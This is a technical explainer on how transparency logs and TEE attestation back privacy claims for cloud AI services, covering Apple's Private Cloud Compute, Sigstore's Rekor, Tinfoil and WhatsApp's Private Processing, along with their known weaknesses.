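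Registered attestations also go out of date. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the code of Flashtestations and warned that the registry depends on outsiders to report when an attestation is no longer valid. If nobody does, the registry keeps listing the machine as trusted. OutLayer, a service that runs customers' code in TEEs, makes each worker register its attestation on the NEAR blockchain just once, before it can run anything, so a reader learns that the worker started correctly but not how long it ran.

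The idea predates these systems. *Genie* (2018), a proposed platform for genetic and health data, stores each enclave's attestation report in a repository and puts a hash of the record on a blockchain. The #MeToo design could log every restart to a ledger, but the paper recommends logging only critical events because the ledger is slow.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a log entry for every decision. After an AI system scores a grant application, its TEE produces a signed bundle with hashes of the application and the result, and an append-only log stores the bundle. Anyone with the bundle and the published reference values can confirm that the approved model and scoring rules were loaded, and that nobody changed the result afterward. This is more practical for a funding agency than for a chatbot, since the agency makes far fewer decisions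 and each one matters a great deal to the applicant.

An informal note by Flashbots suggests using an existing log, Certificate Transparency, which lists the certificates issued for a website's address. If the website runs only on TEEs, its operator could publish an attestation to match each certificate, and a certificate without a match would be suspicious. The advantage is that the list comes from the certificate authorities rather than the operator. However, nodes with the same software may share a certificate, so the list doesn't give the number of machines.

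WhatsApp leaves the record with the user, in an optional report that is off by default and includes attestations from all the TEEs that processed the user's data. If many users pooled these reports, researchers could compare the log with a sample of what actually ran. But the reports also contain the messages the system processed, so few people are likely to share them unedited.

### The worst entry a client will accept

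According to the fleet-wide claim, each node that received data attested to some member of *L*. It does not specify which one, and this limits what a user can rely on. Let *A* be the part of *L* that the client still accepts, and let *s*(*m*) stand for how well the software with measurement *m* protects the user's data. Whoever chooses the software for a node can choose any member of *A*, and the client will send its data all the same. The most that the user can count on is therefore

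the minimum of *s*(*m*) over all *m* in *A*.

Fifty-one excellent releases do not make up for one bad one.

A release can be unsafe without being malicious. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public catalog of software flaws, describes a weakness in Apple's Private Cloud Compute that could let an attacker with a privileged network position obtain sensitive information. Apple fixed it in release 5E290.3, but a client that accepted every logged release would still accept the earlier, vulnerable ones.

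Suppose a programmer in the fleet with weekly releases introduces a flaw in release 12 and the operator repairs it in release 21. Nine releases, 12 to 20, contain the flaw. The repair adds a good entry to the log, but an append-only log cannot drop the nine bad ones, so the minimum does not change. In one respect users are now worse off, because the flaw is public and an attacker can use the log to find old images that contain it. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues call this a rollback attack, in which a malicious cloud provider deploys an outdated version with a known hole. The minimum rises only when clients stop accepting the nine releases, so a log needs expiry dates, revocation or some other way to retire old entries.

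The same reasoning applies to hardware. If a client accepts several kinds of chip and several firmware versions, the minimum is over every combination of software and platform it would accept, and a serious flaw in one platform is enough to lower that minimum.

Random routing reduces the risk from a single bad node. Suppose one node in 10,000 runs a bad image that clients still accept, and the load balancer cannot recognize Alice and picks nodes at random. Each of her requests has a 0.01% chance of reaching that node, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 requests reaches it is about 9.5%. Apple relies on random routing to stop an attacker who has compromised a few machines from targeting a particular user. Random routing does not protect against an operator who installs the bad image on all 10,000 nodes.

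## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and its log of node software

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests that need a larger model than the device can run. An iPhone, iPad or Mac encrypts each request so that only nodes running logged software can read it. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on the user's side and found that summarizing a text uses the cloud, while proofreading one does not. The operating system makes this choice without telling the user.

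### One request

Suppose Alice asks her phone to summarize a long note. If the phone's own model can't do the job, a background program called *privatecloudcomputed* takes over.

1. It asks the load balancer for nodes and gets back a subset of the fleet, made up of nodes that are likely to be ready.
2. It checks each node's certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware.
3. It checks each node's attestation.
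4. It checks that the attested measurement matches a release in the public log.
5. It encrypts the note and gives the key only to the nodes that passed.

For the last step, the device encrypts the request once with a request key, *r*. It then *wraps* the key for each node that passed, which means encrypting *r* with that node's public key, *K*. In essentials, it sends

Enc(*r*, request), together with Enc(*K*, *r*) for each node that has a valid certificate, a valid attestation and a measurement in *L*.

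A node that fails any check gets no wrapped copy of *r*, so it can't open the encrypted note even if the load balancer forwards the note to it. The protection therefore doesn't depend on Alice noticing a warning. If every node fails, no machine can read the request. Apple's announcement does not describe what Alice would then see. In a related test, Dittmar and colleagues made a device use expired access tokens, and it displayed a message that the service was unavailable.

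Because the device encrypts for several nodes at once, each node's key pair must exist before the request arrives. Apple therefore cannot make a new key for every connection, as WhatsApp does, and a stolen key would be useful for longer. To guard against theft, Apple keeps the keys in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, and says that nobody can copy or extract them.

The first node may rely on other nodes. Apple describes such cases in its PCC Security Guide, a technical manual that it revised in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The record lists "transitive trust", in which a node validates other nodes' attestations for the user's device, much as WhatsApp's orchestrator does. For some lookups on servers outside the protected fleet, PCC uses *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic technique that hides which records it fetched, a protection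 that WhatsApp's web searches lack.

All of this depends on *privatecloudcomputed* working correctly, and Apple writes that program too. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced the release of source code for CloudAttestation, which constructs and validates the nodes' attestations, and Thimble, which contains *privatecloudcomputed*. Dittmar and colleagues note that outsiders cannot reproduce Apple's builds, so the published code may differ from the program on Alice's phone. They instead examined the shipped programs on macOS 15.5 and iOS 26.2 and found that the client does use the PCC protocol, with some deviations in how it handles access tokens.

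### What a log entry covers

Apple undertakes to log the measurements of all code that runs on PCC, and to publish the software images so that researchers can compare them with the log. The images include the operating system, the applications and the other relevant executables. (A later section covers the timing of publication and the quality of the inspection.)

The log entry is useful only if the node can't run any other software. A PCC node starts only software that Apple has signed. The Secure Enclave loads a *trust cache*, a signed list of code the node may run, and Apple says nobody can change the list while the node is running. The same mechanism ensures the attestation includes all the code on the node.

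Apple approves each trust cache for one specific node. If the log entry contained details of that node, every node would need its own entry for each release. An appendix to the Guide covers "canonicalization", or putting documents that differ in unimportant ways into one standard form. It explains how to construct a release from an Image4 ticket, the signed document that authorizes software to start on Apple hardware. The standard form presumably omits details specific to one machine, so that every node with the same software matches the same entry.

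The device also needs proof that the entry is in the log. Apple's announcement does not specify whether the node sends this proof or the device fetches it from the log. The Guide has separate appendices on the *attestation bundle*, the package of evidence that a node presents, and on the protocol for communicating with the log. The proof is equally secure either way. Fetching it would reveal little about Alice's request, since thousands of nodes might be running the same release.

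A release doesn't determine everything a node does. In one experiment, Dittmar and colleagues overwrote the signature on an access token with zeros, and PCC still processed the request. Apple's published source code contains a check that should have rejected the token, but the researchers concluded that it did not seem to be active. According to ConductAtlas's list, the Guide covers properties that Apple can configure at runtime. Such a setting might explain why the check seemed inactive, but the researchers did not establish the cause. An auditor may therefore need a node's settings as well as its code to predict its behavior.

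The client's check also ignores what the code does with the data. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the check as

*A*(*B*) = VerifyAttestation(*m*(*B*)) ∧ *m*(*B*) ∈ *L*

where *B* is the server's program, *m*(*B*) is its measurement and ∧ means "and". Nothing on the right-hand side refers to the program's behavior. To illustrate the gap, they built a small imitation of PCC with two photo-processing servers and put both servers' measurements in its log. One server processed a photo and returned it. The other did the same but also kept a *gradient*, the set of numbers that a model would use to learn from the photo.

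Both servers passed the client's checks for all 27 test photos and returned identical files. Husain and Nguyen could reconstruct the 64-by-64-pixel input almost perfectly from a gradient of about 48 KB, with an error of at most 0.00000006 for any pixel. The experiment did not use Apple's servers, and it is not evidence that Apple learns from users' photos. It also assumed that the bad program was already in the log. An auditor would at least see two different measurements there and could compare the two programs. A client that looks only at the returned photos could not make that comparison.

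### Who runs the log

Apple writes the node software, publishes the log that lists it, and makes the devices that check the log. In its announcements about PCC, Apple names no outside party that countersigns the log's checkpoints. When Apple released its research tools in October 2024, the commenter kfreds asked for "witness cosignatures" in a Hacker News thread on *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. A witness is an independent party that signs a checkpoint only if it extends the last one the witness signed.

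Researchers can do some of the checking themselves with Apple's Virtual Research Environment, a set of Mac tools that can list the releases in the log, download the software for each one, and start it in a virtual machine. The tools can also verify that the log is consistent with an earlier checkpoint.

The check would not reveal whether Alice's phone had received the same checkpoint as the researcher. Shiina and colleagues note that detecting that kind of deception requires someone other than the log's operator, such as readers who compare what they were shown. Alice's phone can produce an Apple Intelligence Report, which the Guide describes as the transparency data available on client devices. If Alice shared her report, the researcher could look for any release that her phone had accepted but that was missing from the researcher's copy of the log. That would help only users who shared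 their reports, and Apple's announcements do not mention anyone collecting such reports from many devices.

A commenter in the same Hacker News thread raised the more basic objection that Apple also vouches for the hardware. Apple could certify a key that it had made outside any chip, then use that key to sign an attestation to an ordinary release. In most confidential computing, the company that makes the chip does not run the server, so the server's operator can't do this alone. Apple has had outsiders examine its process, including Ernst & Young, which examined the controls on preparing new nodes over the year to April 2026 in a report published by Apple (2026).

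Another participant, who works on a transparency log called Sigsum, agreed that Apple controls both the servers and the software but argued that the design still reduces what users have to take on faith to a short, explicit list. The participant also said that Apple would have to lie outright to break its promises.

### Why the log needs target diffusion

A log limits which programs can receive Alice's data, but it does not control which node receives her requests. An attacker who has compromised one node would gain much more from Alice's traffic than from random traffic. The attacker doesn't need an unlogged image to compromise a node. The PCC flaw that MITRE cataloged was in logged software, and Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how a researcher exploited it. The program that sets up a node at boot unpacked archives without checking where their files would go. In Apple's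 research environment, the researcher used this to write files with full privileges and redirect the node's telemetry to an outside server.

Apple's defense is *target diffusion*, which tries to ensure that nobody can route a request to a particular node based on who sent it. An attacker who wants a particular user's data must then compromise much of the fleet, which is harder to hide. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called this goal a design idea new to machine learning and noted that it also reduces the danger from hardware that leaks data.

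First, Apple hides Alice's IP address. Her request goes through another company's relay, using a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. The relay sees her address but can't decrypt the request, and Apple's servers receive the request without her address. According to AI Engineer's account of a 2025 conference talk, the speaker identified Cloudflare as the relay. To steer traffic by IP address, an attacker would have to compromise both the relay and Apple's load balancer. The separation also fails if Apple and the relay's operator share addresses.

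Apple still needs to know that each request comes from an eligible device. An ordinary login would identify Alice, so PCC uses *blind signatures*, which let a server sign a token without seeing it. In the RSA version, the server has a public modulus *N*, a public exponent *e* and a secret exponent *d*. Its signature on a token *t* is *t*ᵈ mod *N*, and anyone can check it by raising it to the power *e* mod *N*, which gives back *t*. To hide the token, the device chooses a random number *b* and proceeds as follows.

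1. The device sends *t* · *b*ᵉ mod *N*.
2. The server raises this to the power *d* and returns *t*ᵈ · *b* mod *N*.
3. The device divides by *b* and is left with *t*ᵈ mod *N*, a valid signature on *t*.

With toy values *N* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, *t* = 5 and *b* = 2, the server receives 7 and returns 28. The device divides this by *b* to get the signature 14. When someone later presents the token 5 with the signature 14, the server can confirm that it is genuine (14³ mod 33 = 5) but can't connect it with the earlier exchange. Real systems use much larger numbers and add padding to the token.

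PCC uses blind signatures twice. First, an identity service, which can identify Alice, blindly signs a long-lived token for her device. Her device then sends that token through the relay to a second service, which blindly signs a batch of one-time tokens. Each request includes an unencrypted one-time token, which a gateway checks, and the long-lived token, encrypted so that only the node can read it.

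Dittmar and colleagues found that the deployed system departs from this design in several ways. PCC accepted a one-time token between two and five times, and also accepted one-time tokens that belonged to a different device's long-lived token. Each one-time token also comes with a *salt*, an extra value that ties it to the long-lived token by the formula

nonce = SHA-256(long-lived token ‖ salt).

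Anyone who holds both tokens and the salt can tell which requests came from the same device. The researchers reported these problems to Apple, which clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

The first two problems mainly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service. The salt matters more for privacy, but Apple gives all three values only to the node that handles the request. A compromised node could use them to link two of Alice's requests if both reached it, which random selection makes unlikely. The load balancer, the component that could steer her requests, does not receive the long-lived token in readable form.

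Target diffusion also limits how many nodes can open each request. Suppose there are 10,000 nodes, one of them is compromised, and each device encrypts for 20 nodes chosen at random. The compromised node then has a usable key for 0.2% of requests. If the attacker can also copy traffic inside the data center, the chance of being able to read at least one of Alice's next 1,000 requests is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

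Encrypting for a single node would bring this back to the 9.5% of the earlier example, but the request would fail whenever that node was busy. Encrypting for the whole fleet would let the attacker read everything. Apple's announcement does not give the size of the subset. The Guide also covers a multi-turn agent, which keeps a connection open and carries limited information from one request to the next. If the same node serves the whole connection, Alice is assigned a random node less often, but getting one the attacker controls exposes an entire conversation.

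A compromised load balancer could still offer the bad node to everyone far too often. Apple says outsiders can audit the selection statistically. In the example, 10,000 fair selections should include each node about 20 times, so a node that appeared 2,000 times would stand out.

These protections do not hide the contents of the request from the node. If Alice's note includes her name, software on the node could recognize her and copy only her requests. To be sure of reaching her, however, the operator would have to run that software on every node, because target diffusion prevents it from running the software on one node and sending only Alice there. The release would also need a log entry that auditors could examine. Without the log, nobody outside Apple would have a record of the release.

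### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers for its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning. According to Apple's announcement, the new nodes use NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's devices still accept only software that Apple has approved.

The change partly answers the objection that Apple vouches for its own hardware. On these nodes, Google runs the machines, Intel and NVIDIA make the chips that isolate the data, and Apple controls the software. Because two independent vendors must vouch for the most sensitive components, a forged Intel report would not be enough on its own. But Husain and Nguyen point out that users now depend on more vendors, firmware and supply chains.

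Apple also promises to cover more software than a typical confidential computing service. Usually the client checks the protected virtual machine and treats the host system beneath it as untrusted. But someone who controls the host may be able to infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Apple therefore applies its transparency rules to everything from the firmware and host operating system up to the application, and has promised to publish all the binaries. In the announcement, Apple does not specify whether the new releases share a log with the older ones, or what an entry for the host's software contains.

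Not all of these protections were in place at the start. Apple wrote that the service would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview, but it did not list the missing protections or say when each would arrive. Early users therefore could not tell how much of the usual PCC guarantee applied.

Apple said more technical detail would follow at a conference in June and in an update to the Security Guide later in 2026. It also promised research tools and, through its bounty program, access to live nodes in a research mode. ConductAtlas counted 45 sentences added to the Guide in the July revision, but its list of topics does not mention Google Cloud, Intel or NVIDIA. Also in July, Apple added a prompt that asks for permission before a device sends data to Google Cloud, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending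 data to Google Cloud* (2026).

The prompt does not show where a particular request ended up. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked what evidence of this users would have. The log can't provide it, because an entry covers every node that runs the release. The attestations that Alice's device accepted could partly answer the question. A node with Intel and NVIDIA chips can't run the image for an Apple chip, so the measurement should distinguish Google's data centers from Apple's, but it would not reveal the city or the country.

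## Sigstore's Rekor and what a signature log adds

Apple runs a log for its own fleet, but a smaller provider can use one that somebody else operates, such as Rekor. Rekor is run by Sigstore, an open-source project under the Linux Foundation that helps developers sign software. Chainguard's *An Introduction to Rekor* compares the log to a bulletin board where anyone can post and nobody can take a post down. According to Sigstore, several large software collections, including Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central, adopted its signatures in 2024 and 2025.

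A Rekor entry records a signing event. It contains the digest (hash) of whatever someone signed, the signature, and usually a certificate that identifies the signer. Since Rekor accepts entries from anyone, the value of an entry depends on who signed it.

### Signing without a long-lived key

In conventional signing, a developer guards one private key for years, and a thief who copies it can sign malware until somebody notices. Sigstore's *keyless signing* uses a key for only a few minutes, so nobody has to store it. Verifiers recognize the signer by an identity instead, such as an email address or a *build workflow*, the script an automated service runs to turn source code into a finished program.

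Suppose a workflow on the code-hosting site GitHub has just built a new node image. Sigstore describes the usual sequence.

1. The workflow gets an identity token from GitHub, a signed statement of which workflow is running.
2. It generates a new key pair in memory.
3. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
4. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
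5. The workflow signs the image and uploads the digest, signature and certificate to Rekor.

The private key is never written to disk. Fulcio also publishes each certificate in a separate Certificate Transparency log, and clients are supposed to refuse any certificate that is not in that log.

A sample certificate in the documentation for Sigstore's Go library lists the repository, the workflow file, the branch, the exact version of the source code, and the individual run that produced the program. With a certificate like this, an auditor can start from a log entry and find the source code reportedly used to build the program.

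By the time anyone verifies the signature, the certificate has almost certainly expired. The verifier therefore needs a trusted timestamp to confirm that the signing took place within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. Otherwise, anyone who later obtained the private key could keep signing with it.

### What an entry proves

An entry with a valid timestamp proves that someone who could log in as a particular identity signed a specific digest at a specific time, and it makes this public. Sigstore's *Threat Model* warns that the entry does not show that the signer should have had access to the account, or that the software is any good. An attacker who takes over a developer's account can produce valid entries.

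An entry also doesn't show that any node runs the software. A developer can sign an image and never deploy it, and a server can run an unsigned image. Only the node's attestation connects the image to a machine. Entries don't identify the current release either. In the earlier example, releases 12 to 20 contained a flaw that release 21 repaired. All ten would have valid entries, and the entries for the flawed releases would look the same after the repair.

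The proof also depends on Sigstore and the identity provider. According to the *Threat Model*, an attacker who controls Fulcio can obtain a certificate for any identity and sign any software under that name. An attacker who controls GitHub's identity service can do the same for every GitHub workflow. Controlling only Rekor is less useful to an attacker, who still can't forge a developer's signature but could backdate a signature made with an expired certificate or deny that a genuine entry exists.

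Sigstore can recover from a compromised service by replacing that service's keys. Clients receive the new keys through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing software and keys securely. Sigstore's *Security model* describes a root of trust shared among five keyholders from different companies and academic institutions.

### What changed in Rekor v2

Sigstore made Rekor v2, a redesigned version of the log, generally available in October 2025. Early in 2026, it still expected to make v2 the default within months (Sigstore, 2026), but it has since decided to keep v1 as the default "for the foreseeable future". Sigstore explains that both v2 and the coming move to quantum-resistant signatures require changes to client software. Projects can already choose v2, and current versions of the main Sigstore clients can verify its entries. If a service switches before its users update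 their clients, those clients will reject good nodes.

Rekor v2 stores its tree as tiles. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* also lists several changes that affect what clients and monitors have to do.

**Entry types.** Version 2 dropped nine entry types, four of them for particular package formats, and kept two. One records a signature on a file, and the other records a signed statement about a file, such as how someone built it. Newer clients use the first type for both and send the log only a hash of the statement. This gives monitors less to interpret but also less information. For example, if an AI service puts its node's measurement in a signed statement, a monitor can see that the service signed something but must get the statement elsewhere to learn the measurement. An entry from the service's release workflow with no matching published statement would be suspicious.

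Rekor version 1 returned a signed promise to include the entry, and clients could ask the server for a proof later. Version 2 takes a few seconds to add the entry to the tree, then returns an inclusion proof. The signer is expected to keep the proof in a *bundle* with the signature and certificate. Version 2 servers don't look up proofs on request, so anyone who loses one has to rebuild it from the tiles.

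A client can check the bundle without contacting Rekor, which protects the user's privacy and keeps the service working if Rekor goes down. Sigstore aims for the public log to be available 99.5% of the time, which would allow about 44 hours of downtime a year. An outage would delay new releases but would not stop anyone from sending a prompt. The drawback is that the proof leads to a checkpoint from the time of upload, so someone else has to check that later checkpoints are consistent with it. (Version 2 also supports witnesses, which a later section covers.)

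Rekor version 1 supplied the timestamp as well as the log entry. With version 2, the signer gets the timestamp from a separate authority. Suppose a certificate was valid from 12:00 to 12:10 and a thief obtains the private key at 15:00. The thief now needs a timestamp authority that will issue a false time, whereas under version 1 a dishonest Rekor was enough. But the client has to trust one more key, and it must reject any bundle that has no timestamp. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains how the company's tool AICR uses the new log. AICR will not sign unless it has a timestamp authority, because nobody could verify a signature without a timestamp.

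**Shards.** Sigstore periodically closes the log and opens a new one, called a *shard*, so that no single log grows too large. According to its documentation, this will happen about every six months, while NVIDIA's documentation describes yearly shards. Each shard has its own address and tree. Clients get the current address and key through TUF, and need the keys of closed shards to verify older releases.

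No consistency proof connects one shard's tree to the next, so a monitor has to read the old shard to its end and then start the new one from its first entry. If it misses the switch, it will keep checking a log that no longer changes and find nothing wrong.

### From a signed release to an attested node

Tinfoil, a company that serves open AI models from TEEs, uses Sigstore to publish its reference values. According to Tinfoil, its engineers list the hashes of the firmware, the virtual machine image and the model's weights in a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. When they tag a new release, a GitHub workflow builds the image and calculates the measurement that a genuine chip should report for it. The workflow then signs a statement of that measurement using the keyless method and logs the signature.

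The weights need special treatment because the node loads them after it boots, when the processor has already taken its measurement. The measurement covers the kernel's command line, which contains the hash of the configuration file. That file contains the root of a Merkle tree over the weights, and the node checks each block of the weights against the root as it reads them. Changing a weight would cause an error, and changing the root would change the measurement, so each release fixes one combination of software and model.

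When Alice sends a prompt, her client already knows which repository the software should come from.

1. The client fetches the release's bundle and checks the certificate, the signature and the proof that Rekor contains the entry.
2. It checks that the certificate names the expected repository.
3. It reads the reference value from the signed statement.
4. It fetches the node's attestation and verifies the hardware's signature on it.
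5. It compares the attested measurement with the reference value, and stops if they differ.
6. It checks that the connection uses the public key in the attestation.

This takes two independent signatures. The workflow's signature says what the release should measure, and the chip's signature says what the node did measure.

The client may get the bundle through a caching server that Tinfoil runs. That server can't forge a bundle, but it could serve an old, genuine one and present an outdated release as the latest. Tinfoil is testing a defense in which clients also require evidence, by default no more than seven days old, that a release is still acceptable. Another test feature, available in some Tinfoil clients, lets users accept only one exact release instead.

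The node that Alice's client checks is a router, which reads her request and forwards it to a node that runs the model. The router checks that node in much the same way. Tinfoil compiles the list of trusted repositories into the router's software, so Tinfoil can't substitute a different repository without changing the router's measurement. But the router accepts the latest release from each listed repository. Tinfoil can therefore update the software that runs the model without Alice's client detecting the change, even if she has pinned the router to one exact release. An auditor has to follow the model's repository as well as the router's.

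Tinfoil also leaves some public evidence of what its nodes ran. Each node requests its own website certificate when it boots and includes a hash of its attestation report in the certificate. Certificate authorities log all these certificates, so the public certificate logs contain an entry for every boot, much as the Flashbots note proposed. An auditor would also need the reports behind the hashes to use this evidence, and Tinfoil does not offer a supported tool for reconstructing the checks.

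This system relies unusually heavily on GitHub, which hosts the source code, runs the build, and vouches for the workflow's identity. An attacker who controlled GitHub's build machines could give a malicious image the correct workflow identity. Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025) acknowledged this dependence and described reproducible builds as work in progress. The company now says that its virtual machine image is reproducible.

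### Finding one service in a shared log

If a log is dedicated to one fleet, every entry concerns that fleet. An auditor can read the whole log and ask about anything unfamiliar. In Rekor, a service's entries are scattered among those of every other project. The set *L* in the fleet-wide claim must then be defined by the signer:

*L* = all measurements *m* for which Rekor records a statement signed by *I*,

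where *I* is the identity of the service's release workflow.

Finding all the entries signed by *I* can be hard. NVIDIA wanted to watch for entries that someone else had made in the name of its release workflow. Version 1 of Rekor offered no search by workflow name, so NVIDIA would have had to read every new entry, and its scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Version 2 has no search function, but a reader can download entries in batches of 256. NVIDIA found that this made scanning about a hundred times faster, so one program could keep up. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on a tool that runs such searches and alerts an identity's owner.

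Sigstore also offers a copy of Rekor in a searchable public database. This is convenient for research, but the search results come without proof that they are complete. Sigstore plans a search service for version 2 with an index that users could verify.

Using two versions of Rekor creates another gap. NVIDIA's verifier accepts entries from both because the company's older releases were logged in version 1. An attacker who took over the release workflow could log a malicious release in version 1, where a monitor that reads only version 2 would miss it. The verifier could prevent this by accepting version 1 entries only for releases that predate the switch to version 2.

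The advantage of a shared log is that the AI service doesn't control it. Tinfoil would need Sigstore's cooperation, or a stolen Sigstore key, to show Alice a different history from the one everyone else sees. Apple runs its own log, so it could do this alone.

### Accepting an entry from the wrong signer

Suppose a client skips the identity check and accepts any node whose measurement appears in Rekor. The operator wants to read Alice's conversations, so it builds an image that copies them. It opens a GitHub account under an unrelated name and has a workflow there sign the image's measurement. Fulcio issues a certificate because the workflow is genuine, and Rekor adds the entry because it accepts entries from anyone.

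The operator starts a node with this image and sends Alice's requests to it. The chip correctly reports the image's measurement. Alice's client finds the same measurement in Rekor, with a valid signature and inclusion proof, and sends her prompt.

An auditor who looks up the operator's releases finds only the ordinary ones. The malicious image is also in the log, but under a name with no visible connection to the service, so the auditor has no reason to examine it. The log neither prevents nor exposes the attack. An outsider who could redirect Alice's connection to their own TEE could do the same without breaking into the operator's accounts. If the client had checked the signer, the operator would have had to use its real release workflow, leaving a log entry under its own name.

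Forgetting to check the signer's identity is an easy mistake to make, because every cryptographic check still succeeds. Sigstore's Go library tries to prevent it by requiring programmers who skip the identity check to use an option called "WithoutIdentitiesUnsafe". But a simpler library built on it, git-pkgs' *sigstore* (2026), documents checks of the certificate chain, inclusion proof, signature and digest, but not of the signer's identity. A program that uses this library to decide whom to trust would have to add that check itself.

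The check must also be narrow. If a client accepts any workflow in the right repository, someone who can add a test workflow there may be able to sign a release. An older set of Tinfoil instructions avoids this by requiring the specific file that defines the release workflow, with GitHub as the identity provider. Text patterns can also be too broad. A rule that accepts every account whose name starts with "example" would accept "example-labs", which an attacker could register.

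The client also needs a trustworthy source for the expected identity. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises projects to publish it somewhere that only trusted people can edit. PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, suggests users could instead remember the first identity they see for a package and investigate if a later release has a different one. This would catch a change of signer, but it wouldn't protect users if the first release were already malicious.

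Besides checking the signer's identity, a verifier must check that the Rekor entry matches the file. In January 2026, the CVE Program recorded a flaw in Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool (*Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions*, 2026). Under some settings, Cosign would accept a genuine Rekor entry that was unrelated to the file it was verifying. According to Sigstore, which has since fixed the flaw, an attacker who had stolen a developer's identity could use it to get a malicious file accepted without leaving a record of the signing in Rekor.

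## Checks beyond presence in the log: WhatsApp's Private Processing

A client can be wrong to accept a genuine log entry from the right signer. The entry may come from a test log that nobody monitors, describe a different kind of file from the one the client needs, or predate an important repair. WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs features such as message summaries, once accepted entries with any of these faults. Two security firms found the problems in reviews that Meta commissioned in early 2025, and both reports are public.

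### What Cloudflare signs

Meta calls anything that it logs, such as a software image or a model, an *artifact*. In the design that Meta described in October 2026, the company archives each new artifact and submits its digest to Cloudflare. Cloudflare adds the digest to a log and returns a signature. When a node starts, its host machine hands over the artifact and the signature, and the node later presents the signature to clients as part of its attestation. In essentials, Cloudflare signs

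(namespace, digest, time, epoch),

where the namespace identifies the log that the entry belongs to, and the epoch is a counter that goes up by one with each signature.

Meta sometimes calls this signature an inclusion proof. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) consider the term misleading in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, a report by the security firm NCC Group. Cloudflare's log is a simple list with no Merkle tree, so it has no root hash against which to check a proof. The signature is more like Certificate Transparency's signed timestamp, except that Cloudflare is stating that it has already made the entry, not promising to make it. If Cloudflare signed a digest and left it out of the published log, Alice's phone would still accept the signature.

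The protection therefore depends on Cloudflare acting independently of Meta. In Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) treat collusion between the two companies as out of scope, but they warn that no hash links one epoch to the next. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that WhatsApp's outside providers have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. The deterrent to helping with an attack is the damage to the providers' reputations if someone found out. Even so, Meta can't fake a log entry without a second company's help.

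Cloudflare receives only the digest, so it can't inspect the software it is logging. Anyone at Meta with permission to submit digests can get a valid signature for a malicious image, although auditors can then find the entry in the log. Bakos Lang and colleagues advise Meta to give this permission to as few people as possible. Hess and colleagues recommend that each submission require approval from two engineers on separate teams, one of them responsible for security.

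### Artifact types and namespaces

Meta logs five types of artifact.

| Type | What it contains | Open to outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Binaries | The base image of a node's virtual machine, and the application that runs on it in a container | Yes |
| Revocation lists | The artifacts that Meta has withdrawn | Yes |
| Models | The weights of the language models | No |
| System prompts | The standing instructions given to the models | No |
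| Authorized host identities | The certificates of the processors that Meta has enrolled | Yes |

The last type amounts to a log of machines, while the others cover what those machines load.

Each artifact goes into its own namespace. In October 2026 there were twelve namespaces, including *prod.pc.orchestrator.cvm* for the orchestrator's base image and *prod.pc.predictor.llm* for a language model. Because the base image and the application have separate entries, Meta can update one without the other, and researchers can focus on the part that changed. The namespaces also let a client tell different kinds of node apart.

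Suppose Alice asks for a summary of a group chat. Her phone connects to an orchestrator, which gets the summary from a *predictor*, a node that runs a model.

1. The orchestrator sends its attestation, along with Cloudflare's signatures for its artifacts and the current revocation list.
2. Alice's phone checks these against a policy built into the app. The policy lists the artifacts that an orchestrator must account for and the namespace for each. The phone rejects a base image from any other namespace, including the predictor's.
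3. If every check succeeds, the phone sends the messages.
4. The orchestrator connects to a predictor and checks its attestation in the same way, using a policy for predictors.
5. If these checks succeed too, the orchestrator passes the messages on.

A predictor is also a genuine node running logged software, so a phone that checked only for a valid signature could accept it as an orchestrator.

### Five conditions for accepting an artifact

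In place of a single reference value, Meta sets five conditions, and an artifact must meet all of them.

1. It belongs to a namespace that the verifier trusts.
2. Its signature has not expired, according to a trusted clock.
3. The signature is valid and comes from a trusted key.
4. The verifier has a valid revocation list.
5. The artifact is not on that list.

Under the fourth condition, the verifier rejects the artifact if the revocation list is missing or out of date, so an attacker cannot avoid revocation by withholding the list.

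A signature's lifetime depends on how often Meta expects to replace the artifact. Meta releases a new base image every week, and the signatures on base images last for weeks. It updates models irregularly, and their signatures last for months. A single revocation list covers every type of artifact. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list expires after 24 hours. Running nodes keep a channel to the host open to receive new lists.

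These limits reduce *A*, the set of entries that clients still accept. In the earlier example of a fleet with weekly releases, releases 12 to 20 contained a flaw that release 21 repaired. If signatures last three weeks, the period Hess and colleagues give for WhatsApp's base images, clients already refuse releases 12 to 18 when release 21 appears. They accept release 19 for another week and release 20 for another two. If the operator revokes both, clients stop accepting them within about a day.

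Revocation can take that long because the client gets the list through the node, and a dishonest host can keep supplying an old one. Suppose Cloudflare signs a list at noon on Monday and the operator revokes release 20 a minute later. The three o'clock list includes release 20, but the noon list doesn't, and it remains valid until noon on Tuesday.

A shorter validity period would narrow this gap but make the service more dependent on Cloudflare. If Cloudflare stopped signing, clients would refuse every node as soon as the newest list expired. Because a new list is issued every three hours, the companies would normally have at least 21 hours to recover before that happened.

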